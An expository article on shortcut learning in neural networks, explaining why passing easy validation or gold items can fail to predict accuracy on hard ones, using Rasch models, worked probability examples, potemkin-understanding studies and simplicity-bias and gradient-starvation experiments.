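# Shortcut solutions that pass easy validation items but fail on hard ones

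## What a pass on easy items is taken to show

People usually find out how often a machine-learning model is right by testing it on items. An item is a single question or case whose answer can be scored right or wrong, such as a photograph of an animal that the model has to name. A gold item is one whose correct answer the examiner already knows. Validation means measuring a model's accuracy on labelled items to decide whether to trust it on unlabelled ones. Employers of human raters use a similar check called a qualification test, a short set of gold items that a rater must pass before getting work.

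Gold items are mostly easy, but the work that follows is often hard. This matters for neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A network can get the easy items right by using a shortcut, a rule that doesn't help on the hard ones. It can then get the same score on the gold items as a person who has the real skill.

### Why the known answers are mostly easy ones

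Hard items are expensive to label, and even experts can label them incorrectly. According to *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on how far to trust language models as judges, an expert oncologist's labelling time can cost up to $500 an hour, and some tasks take several hours. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes hard data as "by definition difficult to label correctly" and cites earlier work in which PhD holders and PhD students got as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong, although the problems had objective answers.

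FrontierMath is a benchmark (a fixed set of items for comparing models) of problems that expert mathematicians write and vet. A typical problem takes a specialist hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the benchmark, announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), 42% of the problems had errors; Epoch AI corrected 135 of them and removed 12.

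So examiners use items whose answers they are sure of. In crowdsourcing, where companies hand out small tasks to many online workers, *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes gold questions as a fundamental and widely used form of quality control. According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), requesters typically mix them with regular questions so that workers cannot spot them. Some are very easy. One check in *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), a study of long-term crowd workers, paired the description "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress.

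Treating a pass on easy items as evidence about hard ones is easier to defend when the workers are people, because the examiner mainly wants to know whether they are trying. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) makes that assumption explicit. In one version of its model, an annotator comparing two texts either judges with full commitment or flips a coin, and the probability of commitment is the same for every pair. If that is right, a pass on easy pairs is also evidence about hard ones, since only effort was in doubt. The paper also reports a test on 90 annotators, in which those who answered every gold question correctly were more accurate on the other questions too. The reported accuracy is an average over those other questions, so it doesn't show how this group did on the hardest of them.

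An examiner testing a network needs to find out which rule produces its answers, not how much effort went into them. A rule can work very well on one kind of item and be useless on another.

### Two ways for the inference to fail

When a network passes easy items, the pass is taken to show that it will also get hard ones right. This inference can fail if the network passed by using a surface cue or a memorised answer.

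A surface cue is a feature of an item, such as its length or a word in it, that correlates with the right answer without being the reason for it. If the correct option in a multiple-choice test is usually the longest, a network can score well by picking the longest option. An item is cue-aligned when following the cue gives the right answer and cue-conflicting when it gives the wrong one.

Memorised answers come from contamination, which occurs when test items, or near copies of them, appear in a model's training data. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define memorisation as the near-exact reproduction of previously seen text, which typically works only if the wording changes very little. They distinguish it from a milder problem, "task contamination", in which the training data include a benchmark's practice examples but not its test items. A model trained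 on three school word problems of a certain type may still have to work out the fourth, but after ten thousand it may need only a familiar pattern to answer the next one. In all these cases, the final answer alone does not show how the model reached it.

### Shortcut and intended solution

The terms "shortcut" and "intended solution" come from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. The intended solution is the rule that the test was meant to detect, and it works in both settings. In the paper's example, a network seems to classify cows well but fails when the cow is not on grass, because it had been using the grass to classify them.

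Geirhos and colleagues take the cow example from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports a commercial image tagger's results on three photographs. The tagger labelled a cow on a pasture "Cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "Cow" was not among its top five labels for either of the two seaside pictures. Three pictures are too few to measure the problem. The paper does measure it for wild animals photographed by automatic cameras. A network trained on pictures from ten cameras misclassified 19% of new pictures from those cameras and 41% of pictures from nine cameras it had not been trained on. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to the animal, the errors were 8% and 20%. Cropping removes most of the background, yet the error still more than doubled on the unfamiliar cameras, so scenery is probably not the whole explanation (lighting and camera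 angle also differ between sites). In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022) report that a classifier they trained recognised cows on grass but did poorly on a cow in a house.

Whether a test exposes the grass rule depends on where the test pictures come from. Developers usually shuffle all their labelled data, train on one part and test on the rest. The training and test items then come from the same distribution, so every kind of picture turns up about as often in both. Such items are called "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). If cows stand on grass in the training pictures, they also do in the test pictures, and the grass rule passes. An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test uses items that differ systematically from the training data, such as cows on beaches.

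Geirhos and colleagues show the difference with a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. No i.i.d. test can separate these rules, because all three give the same answers on it. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, accuracy fell to chance, so the network had been using position. They concede that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", and nothing in the training pictures marks shape rather than position as the right rule.

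Wen and colleagues put the definition into symbols. Let L be a rule's average penalty for wrong answers, measured either on the training distribution ("in") or on a different one ("out"). Then a rule is a shortcut if

L_in(shortcut) ≈ L_in(intended) and L_out(shortcut) ≫ L_out(intended).

Out-of-distribution items are different from the training items, but not necessarily harder. For example, a person can name a cow on a beach as easily as a cow in a field. A model's failure on out-of-distribution items therefore doesn't by itself show that it fails on hard ones.

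People and animals can also pass tests in unintended ways. Geirhos and colleagues retell a colleague's story about rats that seemed to tell the colours of a maze apart but were smelling the paint. They also describe a pupil who learns a chapter by rote and gets a good mark on a multiple-choice exam. They warn against tacitly assuming that human-like performance implies a human-like strategy. An examiner makes this assumption when they credit a network with a skill because a person with the same score would have it.

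### Four meanings of "easy"

"Easy" can refer to at least four properties of an item, and much of the disagreement over easy and hard items comes from switching between them. An invented item for each property shows how they differ.

- **Easy for people to answer.** A photograph shows a cow in an underground car park. A small child can name the animal. For a network that goes by grass the item is cue-conflicting, and the network gets it wrong.
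- **Easy for people to label.** Which two prime numbers multiply to 1,022,117? Whoever set the question started from 1,009 and 1,013, so the label cost nothing. Finding the factors by hand is a long afternoon's work.
- **Answered correctly by most models.** What is the atomic number of hafnium? Few people could say. The answer, 72, is in every periodic table on the web, and a language model (a network trained on large amounts of text) will very likely produce it.
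- **Cue-aligned.** A photograph shows a meadow in thick fog, with a blurred shape that is in fact a cow. People hesitate between cow and horse. The grass rule gives "cow" and is right.

Hase and colleagues list five senses in which a problem can be hard for people: it needs special training, takes longer, leaves people unsure of their answer, divides people of similar expertise, or has a known solution method that is costly or unreliable. They use seven measures of hardness, from school grade to the length of the answer, and find that these differ a good deal.

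Data also show a gap between what is difficult for people and what is difficult for models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. They estimated each item's difficulty from these answers with the Rasch model, a formula that gives the chance of a right answer from the solver's ability and the item's difficulty. They then compared the resulting difficulty ranking with human measures such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, most of the correlations were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems.

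Some caution is due because length is a crude measure of human difficulty, and the mathematics problems all came from the hardest level of their collection, so their difficulty may vary too little to show a strong correlation. But *RIDE* (2025) also finds a modest correlation, 0.34, between the difficulty of mathematics problems for 35 models and ratings on a scale made for human competitors.

One item that Kordi and colleagues print, for third-graders, asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already going. It is in the hardest tenth for models, and two large models from 2024, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, both got it wrong. Another item, labeled postgraduate, asks for a distinctive feature of "High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering". It is in the easiest tenth, and both models got it right. The correct option mentions "short, intense plasma pulses",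 so a reader who knows no physics could match "pulses" to "Impulse". The scores don't show whether the models did something similar.

Asking a model to sort the items by difficulty does not solve the problem either. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports a trial on items from a large reading and writing test with records of how test-takers had done. The best model's agreement with the real difficulty levels was 0.578, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. All the models had trouble recognising hard items, and the more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to rate items as easier than they were. Conversely, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) uses ratings from human play to divide easy chess puzzles from hard ones, but cautions that a puzzle easy for people can be hard for a model and vice versa.

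### When a shortcut fails on hard items

Suppose a network answers "cow" whenever a photograph contains grass and "no cow" otherwise. Its accuracy on any set of photographs is the share in which cow and grass are either both present or both absent. Say that share is 95% among the photographs that are easy for people. If the hard photographs are hard because of fog, and the cows are still in their fields, the share may be 95% there too, so the network does as well on the hard items as on the easy ones, and possibly better than people do. If the hard photographs are hard because they show cows half hidden and in odd places, the share, and therefore the network's accuracy, might be 30%, even though its rule and its score on the easy items are the same as before.

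A shortcut fails on hard items only where those items tend to lack the cue it relies on. Memorised answers likewise fail on hard items if those items are new. A model that relies on memorisation may be more likely to solve a famous hard problem whose solution is widely available online than a newly written easy one.

The way examiners choose gold items could make the easy items also the ones where a surface cue, such as length, points to the right answer. Liu and colleagues use a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and keep the pairs on which it is most confident. If that confidence rests partly on the cue, the gold set will fill up with pairs where the cue points to the right answer, and pairs where it points to the wrong one will stay in the unlabelled remainder. This is only a possibility, and someone has to check it for each test by counting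 how often the cue points to the right answer among the hard items. That requires correct labels for at least a sample of the hard items.

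## Formal arguments: when an easy pass predicts a hard one

An examiner without labels for the hard items has only a score on the easy items and some reason to think it predicts performance on the hard ones. Exam designers have a precise version of this reasoning, which depends on an assumption about who is taking the exam.

### One ability for all items

In the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer is

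P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

A solver whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. The chance is 73% if the solver's ability is one point above the difficulty, and 95% if it is three points above.

In the Rasch model, a solver's accuracy on easy items predicts their accuracy on hard ones. The odds of a right answer are its probability divided by the probability of a wrong one, and the model sets them equal to exp(ability − difficulty). Dividing a solver's odds on an easy item by their odds on a hard one cancels out ability, so the ratio depends only on the two difficulties and is the same for every solver. Suppose this ratio was 10 on past exams. A new solver who gets 95% of the easy items right has odds of 19 to 1 on them, so the model predicts odds of 1.9 to 1 on the hard items, or about 66% accuracy, before the solver has tried any.

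This works only if a single ability number applies to all the items and each item is equally difficult for all solvers of the same ability. A solver who gets the easy items right by a different method from everyone else has a different ratio, which can't be estimated from past exams.

Anyone who summarizes a model by its total benchmark score is already making this assumption, according to a theorem restated by Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. Two answer sheets can have the same total and differ only in that one has item A right and item B wrong, while the other has the reverse. If the total contains everything the answers reveal about ability, the ratio of the two sheets' probabilities must be the same for strong and weak solvers. If a solver's answers are also independent of each other once ability is fixed, that ratio equals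 the odds of getting A right divided by the odds of getting B right. An odds ratio that is constant across solvers gives the Rasch formula.

Real benchmarks may involve several abilities. In that case, Truong and colleagues give each item a weight for how much each ability helps on it, and a weight can be negative. A tendency to recognize cows by the grass around them would help on pictures of cows in fields and hurt on pictures of cows on beaches, so the networks that do best on the field pictures might do worst on the beach pictures. This can't happen in a Rasch model, because solvers who do well on one item tend to do well on every other.

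Truong and colleagues use this to look for faulty questions, flagging those whose results conflict with results on the rest of the benchmark. Experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions they checked. But a sound cue-conflicting item could show the same pattern if many of the models rely on the cue, so deleting flagged items without reading them might remove the ones that expose a shortcut.

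### Difficulties measured on people

Exam designers estimate item difficulties from the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that a score loses its meaning when the solver comes from outside that population. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot is dead.

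The condition they want researchers to test is measurement invariance. It holds if solvers with the same ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, with F for the distribution of the answers X,

F(X | ability, group) = F(X | ability).

Invariance can fail because the items work differently for networks, or because networks have nothing that corresponds to the human trait.

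Much of their evidence comes from personality questionnaires, on which people average near the middle of a five-point scale (between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample). Some items are worded in opposite directions, so a model that always picks the same option also averages near the middle after scoring. A researcher who compares only the averages will conclude that the model is human-like.

Their conclusion, that researchers should stop using human tests on AI, is stronger than the problem of hard items requires. A personality questionnaire has no right answers to check the score against, but someone can check accuracy on hard items with enough effort. An examiner who only wants to predict that accuracy doesn't have to show that a network shares a trait with people. Easy and hard accuracy only need to be correlated across networks, and the examiner can estimate that correlation from networks'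 answers, even to questions written for people. Kordi and colleagues found near-zero correlations between human and model difficulty, which is a good reason not to use human exam results to estimate how easy and hard accuracy are related in networks.

### Why very easy items carry little information

Even when the Rasch model holds, an item that the solver almost always gets right is poor evidence of ability. Fisher information is the usual measure of how much one answer narrows down the estimate of ability. *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter on test design from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that in the Rasch model it equals P(1 − P), where P is the solver's chance of answering correctly. It is highest, at 0.25, when that chance is 50%, and falls to 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. Information adds up over items, so it takes about 25 items at 99% to match a single item at 50%.

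With the ratio of 10 from the earlier example, a solver who is right on 95% of easy items will be right on 66% of hard ones, and one who is right on 99% will be right on 91%. An examiner using easy items therefore has to tell 95% from 99%, and twenty items are not enough for that. The weaker solver gets all twenty right 36% of the time and the stronger one 82% of the time, so a perfect score is only 2.3 times as likely from the stronger solver. Getting three out of three hard items right is 2.7 times as likely from the stronger solver.

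A longer easy test would solve this problem. Over 200 easy items, the weaker solver would miss about ten and the stronger about two. But a longer test may not help if some solvers use a shortcut.

### An example with three kinds of solver

Suppose the items are yes/no questions and there are three kinds of solver. Skilled solvers have the intended solution, shortcut users follow a cue that is useless on the hard items, and careless solvers often don't try. The accuracies and starting shares below are illustrative, not measured.

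| | Right on easy items | Right on hard items | Share of people, before → after 20 out of 20 | Share of networks, before → after 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 95% | 85% | 60% → 92.2% | 45% → 50.0% |
| Shortcut user | 95% | 50% | 5% → 7.7% | 45% → 50.0% |
| Careless | 70% | 55% | 35% → 0.1% | 10% → 0.02% |
| **Expected accuracy on hard items** | | | 73% → 82% | 66% → 67.5% |

Each "after" share is the starting share multiplied by the chance that such a solver gets all 20 easy items right, then rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%. That chance is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, for skilled solvers and shortcut users, and 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%, for careless solvers.

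The easy test removes careless solvers very well. They were the main problem among people, so a person's pass is strong evidence of success on hard items. A pass is even stronger evidence for Liu and colleagues' annotator, who either commits fully or flips a coin, because that case has no shortcut users. The networks included few careless solvers, and the test doesn't remove shortcut users. Another 80 right answers would raise the person's expected hard accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point and would leave the network's at 67.5%. Skilled solvers and shortcut users are expected to get the same results on easy items, so these results can't be used to distinguish them. A single ability number would therefore have to give both groups the same accuracy on hard items, which doesn't fit the example.

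Ten hard gold items distinguish skill from a shortcut much better. A skilled solver gets all ten right 20% of the time and a shortcut user 0.1% of the time, so a perfect score favours skill by about 200 to 1. After a perfect score, the network's expected accuracy on further hard items is about 85%. But most skilled solvers will miss one or two. Nine out of ten favours skill by about 36 to 1 and eight out of ten by only about 6 to 1, so an examiner may want more than ten items.

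The gap between the person and the network comes entirely from the starting shares. If shortcuts were as rare among networks as they are among people here, passing would predict the same hard-item accuracy for both. The result also depends on how often the shortcut gives the right answer on hard items. If shortcut users got 80% of these right, because the cue still usually indicated the correct answer, a network that passed would have an expected accuracy of 82.5%, and there would be little to worry about. If they got 20% right, the expected accuracy would be 52.5%. These numbers have to come from experiments.

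### When one network gives all the labels

The expected accuracy of 67.5% is an average of two different outcomes. The network will label about 850 of 1,000 hard items correctly if it is skilled, and about 500 if it uses the shortcut. A total near 675 is very unlikely, because the network labels every item by the same rule and so repeats the same error across items.

Now suppose that an employer hires 100 people who passed the same test. About 92 will be skilled and 8 will use a shortcut, and if they share the work equally, their combined accuracy will be close to 82%. The employer can instead give each item to three people and take the majority answer. If their errors were independent, this would raise accuracy to about 92%. The real gain is smaller because an ambiguous item misleads many people at once, but some errors still cancel. Asking one network three times helps little, because a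 shortcut usually leads to the same wrong answer each time.

Several different networks would help to the extent that they make different mistakes. Their mistakes may not differ much. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) cites several studies in which leading models often made highly correlated mistakes.

### The keystone argument

In the example, 5% of people use a shortcut. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, in effect set this share to zero. They argue that a short exam can test whether someone understands a concept, even though it contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. This works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and exam writers pick questions that catch those misunderstandings.

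Formally, let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as all candidate haikus. An interpretation is a function f that marks each string as valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct one. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

In other words, no human misunderstanding gets everything in S right.

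As an invented example, take the haiku, which has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose people get this wrong in only two ways: some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others accept any three-line poem. Then a keystone set needs only two poems, a 5-7-5 poem that the first group would reject and a 3-3-3 poem that the second group would accept. But a network might accept every three-line poem whose middle line is the longest. It would judge both test poems correctly and still wrongly accept a 4-9-4 poem.

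Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding" for cases where a model gets the whole keystone set right but has the wrong interpretation. Each string it then gets wrong is a potemkin. They write F_l for the set of interpretations that language models can have, and show that keystones are valid tests of models if F_l = F_h.

This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. It would be enough for every interpretation in F_l to be in F_h too, or for no wrong interpretation in F_l to pass S. Under any of these conditions, the examiner has to know something about how models go wrong, which they couldn't learn from even a century of human exam results.

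### The test with 32 concepts

To test whether models misunderstand concepts as people do, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what it is. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They graded the definitions themselves and found 94.2% of them correct.

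A model that had defined a concept correctly then had to use it in three tasks. In the classification task, it judged whether something was an example of the concept, such as whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a certain bias. In the generation task, it produced an example under extra constraints, such as including dialogue and the word "gravity". In the editing task, it changed an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o explained correctly that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a poem whose first line ended in "out" by ending the third line in "soft". When asked whether these two words rhyme, it correctly said no.

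The failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing, but the classification rate is on a different scale. Guessing gets half of the yes/no classification items right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 correspond to chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the classification answers were wrong. They did not double the other rates, so 40% each of the generated examples and the edits were wrong.

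*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critical LessWrong post, objects that doubling inflates the numbers and gives a table that undoes the scaling. But the table halves all three columns, so it shows only half the real failure rate for generation and editing. In one version of their paper, Mancoridis and colleagues give 0.44 as the overall rate for classification, but the rates for the seven models are the same in both versions and average 0.55.

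A second procedure needs no human graders. The researchers gave each model questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. When the model got one right, they had it write five related questions, answer them, and also produce a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then graded the answers, and each wrong grade counted as a potemkin. The overall rate was 0.62, but this rate is doubled too, so 31% of the grades were wrong.

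They call this a lower bound on the true rate because the procedure misses any wrong answer that the model accepts as correct. When a model rejects its own answer, they reason, it misunderstood something either when answering or when grading. But a model that makes an arithmetic mistake, or fails to put a real error into the "wrong" version, also adds to the rate. So 0.62 is a lower bound only if all of these count as conceptual misunderstandings.

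The researchers also asked models to produce examples and non-examples of the 32 concepts, and then to classify what they had produced. The models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases, which doubles to a scaled rate of 0.22. The scaled rate was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in the automated procedure, with a rate of 0.66 compared with 0.46.

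### Whether a definition is a fair keystone

One objection, in the LessWrong post, is that students also memorise definitions without being able to apply them. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for the claim about people. If some people can define a haiku but can't recognise one, then a definition is not a keystone, and a model that fails in the same way is failing as a person might. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede the point. They tried adding classification items to the keystone and counted how often a model that passed got ten further items right. They report that this share rose from 0.19 with a definition alone to 0.40 with four added items.

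They call the gain modest, but the share doubled, roughly as expected if using a concept is better evidence than defining it. Ten out of ten is also a demanding standard, since a solver with an 85% chance of getting each item right meets it only about 20% of the time.

The researchers did not give the same tasks to people. They support the claim that people who understand the concepts would not fail in these ways with selected examples of model errors that people would be unlikely to make. The estimate in the LessWrong post that the human failure rate is "probably not 20-30%" is a guess. Some of the tasks are hard. In the game theory part, a model might have to write a three-by-three payoff table in which all the numbers differ and exactly a stated number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. The average failure rate for generation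 was about 0.71 in game theory and 0.16 for psychological biases, and the constraints may explain part of that gap. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 judgements on editing, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory.

Even so, a model's correct definition of a concept doesn't show that it can use the concept. The seven models defined nearly every concept correctly but often failed to use it, and that result holds whatever people would have scored. The study gives much weaker support to the contrast between models and people, which a human baseline would settle.

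### Evidence from newer models

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Nobody appears to have rerun the 32-concept benchmark on models from 2026. The closest study, by Mancoridis and Hitzig, covers 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It measures only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency. Models scored 0.89 when judging examples of a concept that they had produced and 0.67 when judging non-examples. The average is 0.78, which equals the older study's self-contradiction score of 0.22 when converted to this scale. The two studies used different concepts and prompts, so the comparison doesn't measure progress, but it gives no sign that the problem had gone away by late 2025.

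Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared self-agreement with clinician-confirmed medical mistakes. The models averaged 90% on medical exam questions. Models with higher self-agreement also repeated more of the confirmed mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for exam performance. This result is tentative because the study covered only ten models (p = 0.036), and within a single model, self-agreement did not predict which concepts the model would get wrong. Still, it is a reason not to substitute self-agreement for hard gold items.

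*The Grounding Gap* (2026) bears on whether models go wrong in the ways people do. It reports that 21 models described abstract concepts quite differently from people but much like one another, and that larger models were no closer to people. The models mentioned inner states less often than people did. However, describing a concept unusually is not the same as misunderstanding it, and the models showed a reasonable grasp of the categories when they had to rate concepts instead of describing them.

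For *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping some words. They then asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, whether each definition was correct. Most of the models caught the false definitions but also rejected many true ones, although the researchers had expected them to accept the true ones and miss the false ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, and often accepted definitions even after noting a problem with them. A model that rejects everything would get a perfect score on the false definitions, so an examiner who used only those as gold items would credit it with expert knowledge.

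## Controlled experiments in which a shortcut is built in

The example with three kinds of solver assumed that half of the networks that passed the easy test used a shortcut. To find out when networks actually learn shortcuts, researchers deliberately build one into the training data. Because they know both the cue and the intended solution, they can test the trained network on items where the two give different answers and see which one it uses.

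### A worked case with two features

The smallest such experiment can be done on paper. Every item has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two numbers that a classifier can use. The cue s equals y on easy items and is set to +1 or −1 by a coin flip on hard ones. The true feature c is 0.1 times y on all items, so it is small but always has the same sign as y.

A linear classifier gives each number a weight, computes

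score = w_s·s + w_c·c,

and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the penalty for wrong or unsure answers. Here it starts with both weights at zero. Each item changes a weight in proportion to y times the number which that weight multiplies. On an easy item y·s = 1 and y·c = 0.1, so every step changes w_s ten times as much as w_c. After any number of steps, w_s = 10·w_c.

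The score on an easy item is 10w_c·y + 0.1w_c·y = 10.1w_c·y, which has the right sign, so the classifier gets 100% of easy items right. On a hard item whose cue points the wrong way, the score is −10w_c·y + 0.1w_c·y = −9.9w_c·y, which has the wrong sign. Half of the hard items are like this, so accuracy on hard items is 50%. A classifier that used c alone would classify all easy and hard items correctly.

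Adding a single cue-conflicting item to the training set would help, because the classifier can only get it right if w_c is more than ten times w_s. Gradient descent eventually reaches such weights, although it may take a very long time if there are many easy items. Adding more easy items doesn't help, because each one pushes the weights in the same 10-to-1 direction.

The only advantage s has over c in the easy items is its larger size. If c were 10y instead of 0.1y, w_c would grow ten times as fast as w_s and the classifier would get every hard item right.

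### Simple features and complex ones

Most neural networks are nonlinear and can learn complicated rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when several features predict the label perfectly but some require a more complicated rule than others. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of cuts a classifier needs to separate the two classes using that feature alone. If all negative values belong to one class and all positive values to the other, the classifier needs one cut. If the classes alternate along the line in five stretches, it needs four.

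The researchers trained several types of network on items with one simple (single-cut) feature and many complex (four-cut) features. To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the items so that it no longer matched the labels. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features at once made no difference, even in a test with 249 of them. Once the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy with the same amount of data.

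They found the same with pictures. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks classified every picture correctly using only the digit, and replacing the photographs had no effect on their answers. One of them, GoogLeNet, can tell these cars from these trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Testing the four networks on more pictures of this kind would wrongly suggest that they had learned to recognise trucks.

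In another experiment, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple one and scored about 94% to 95% on new items. Networks can therefore rely on a shortcut even when it lowers their accuracy on an ordinary i.i.d. test. The examiner would not notice the shortcut, because 95% looks like a good result.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. With d input numbers, the weight on the simple feature ends up roughly √d times as large as the weight on the complex one, which hardly moves from its starting value. They tried the common remedy of training several networks independently and combining their answers, but the combined network still ignored the complex features. A majority vote among several networks could have the same problem.

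It is harder to say how far this applies to ordinary data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use partly artificial datasets because features are easier to define there. For example, there is no way to count the cuts needed to recognise a cow's shape. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) adds that a preference for simple rules can do harm without any obvious shortcut. If one group of items is more complex for the network than another, the network may do worse on that group even when the training data contain equal numbers of both, so a gap between easy and hard items does not prove that the network uses a shortcut.

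### Why the other feature never catches up

The worked case shows how a cue gets ahead. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, explain why further training doesn't correct this. Networks that classify usually train with a penalty called cross-entropy, which shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident in the right answer. For the linear classifier above, an item's effect on the weights is proportional to

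1 / (1 + exp(y·score)).

Logistic loss scales each item's gradient by 1/(1 + exp(y·score)), which is 0.5 at the start, when the score is zero, and 0.007 once y·score reaches 5. Once the cue has made the network confident about the correct label for an item, that item barely changes any weight, including the weights of features the network has yet to learn. The name "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which uses it for the way frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones.

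Pezeshki and colleagues define the effect as follows. Let r_i be the strength of feature i in the training data and z_j\* the fully trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j\* / d(r_i²) < 0,

so that strengthening one feature weakens the network's response to the other. They prove that this happens in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. They also retell a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A network that follows the arrows makes no mistakes on the book's games, so it gets no further signal to learn chess.

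One test uses Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network must classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Colour agrees with the label on 80% to 90% of the training pictures but on only 10% of the test pictures. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that relies on shape can't exceed 75% accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on test pictures |
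|---|---|---|
| Standard, with colour | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Standard, on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| With a penalty on confident outputs | 70.0% | 68.4% |

The last row supports the explanation. If confidence stops learning, a penalty on confident outputs should let the network learn shape as well as colour, and it seems to. On blank pictures with only the misleading colour, both colour-trained networks scored 9.4%, so the network trained with the penalty had also learned the colour cue. But it was less confident in that cue, and the shape of the digit could outweigh it.

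An examiner who uses this remedy still needs hard items. Pezeshki and colleagues used the test pictures to choose the settings for every method they compared, which they say is not generally possible. Colour also predicted the training labels correctly more often than shape did, so a person who saw only the training pictures and their labels would have good reason to use it too.

### How easily a network can extract a feature

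In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties of a feature that Colored MNIST mixes together. Predictivity is how often the feature gives the right label on the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They generated data in which the true feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut was right no more often than that, and made the shortcut more available by scaling it up.

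A network that uses a correlated cue is not always making a mistake, because even the best possible classifier may give the cue some weight. The researchers therefore subtract the best classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's:

bias = reliance(network) − reliance(best classifier).

When both features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased toward it.

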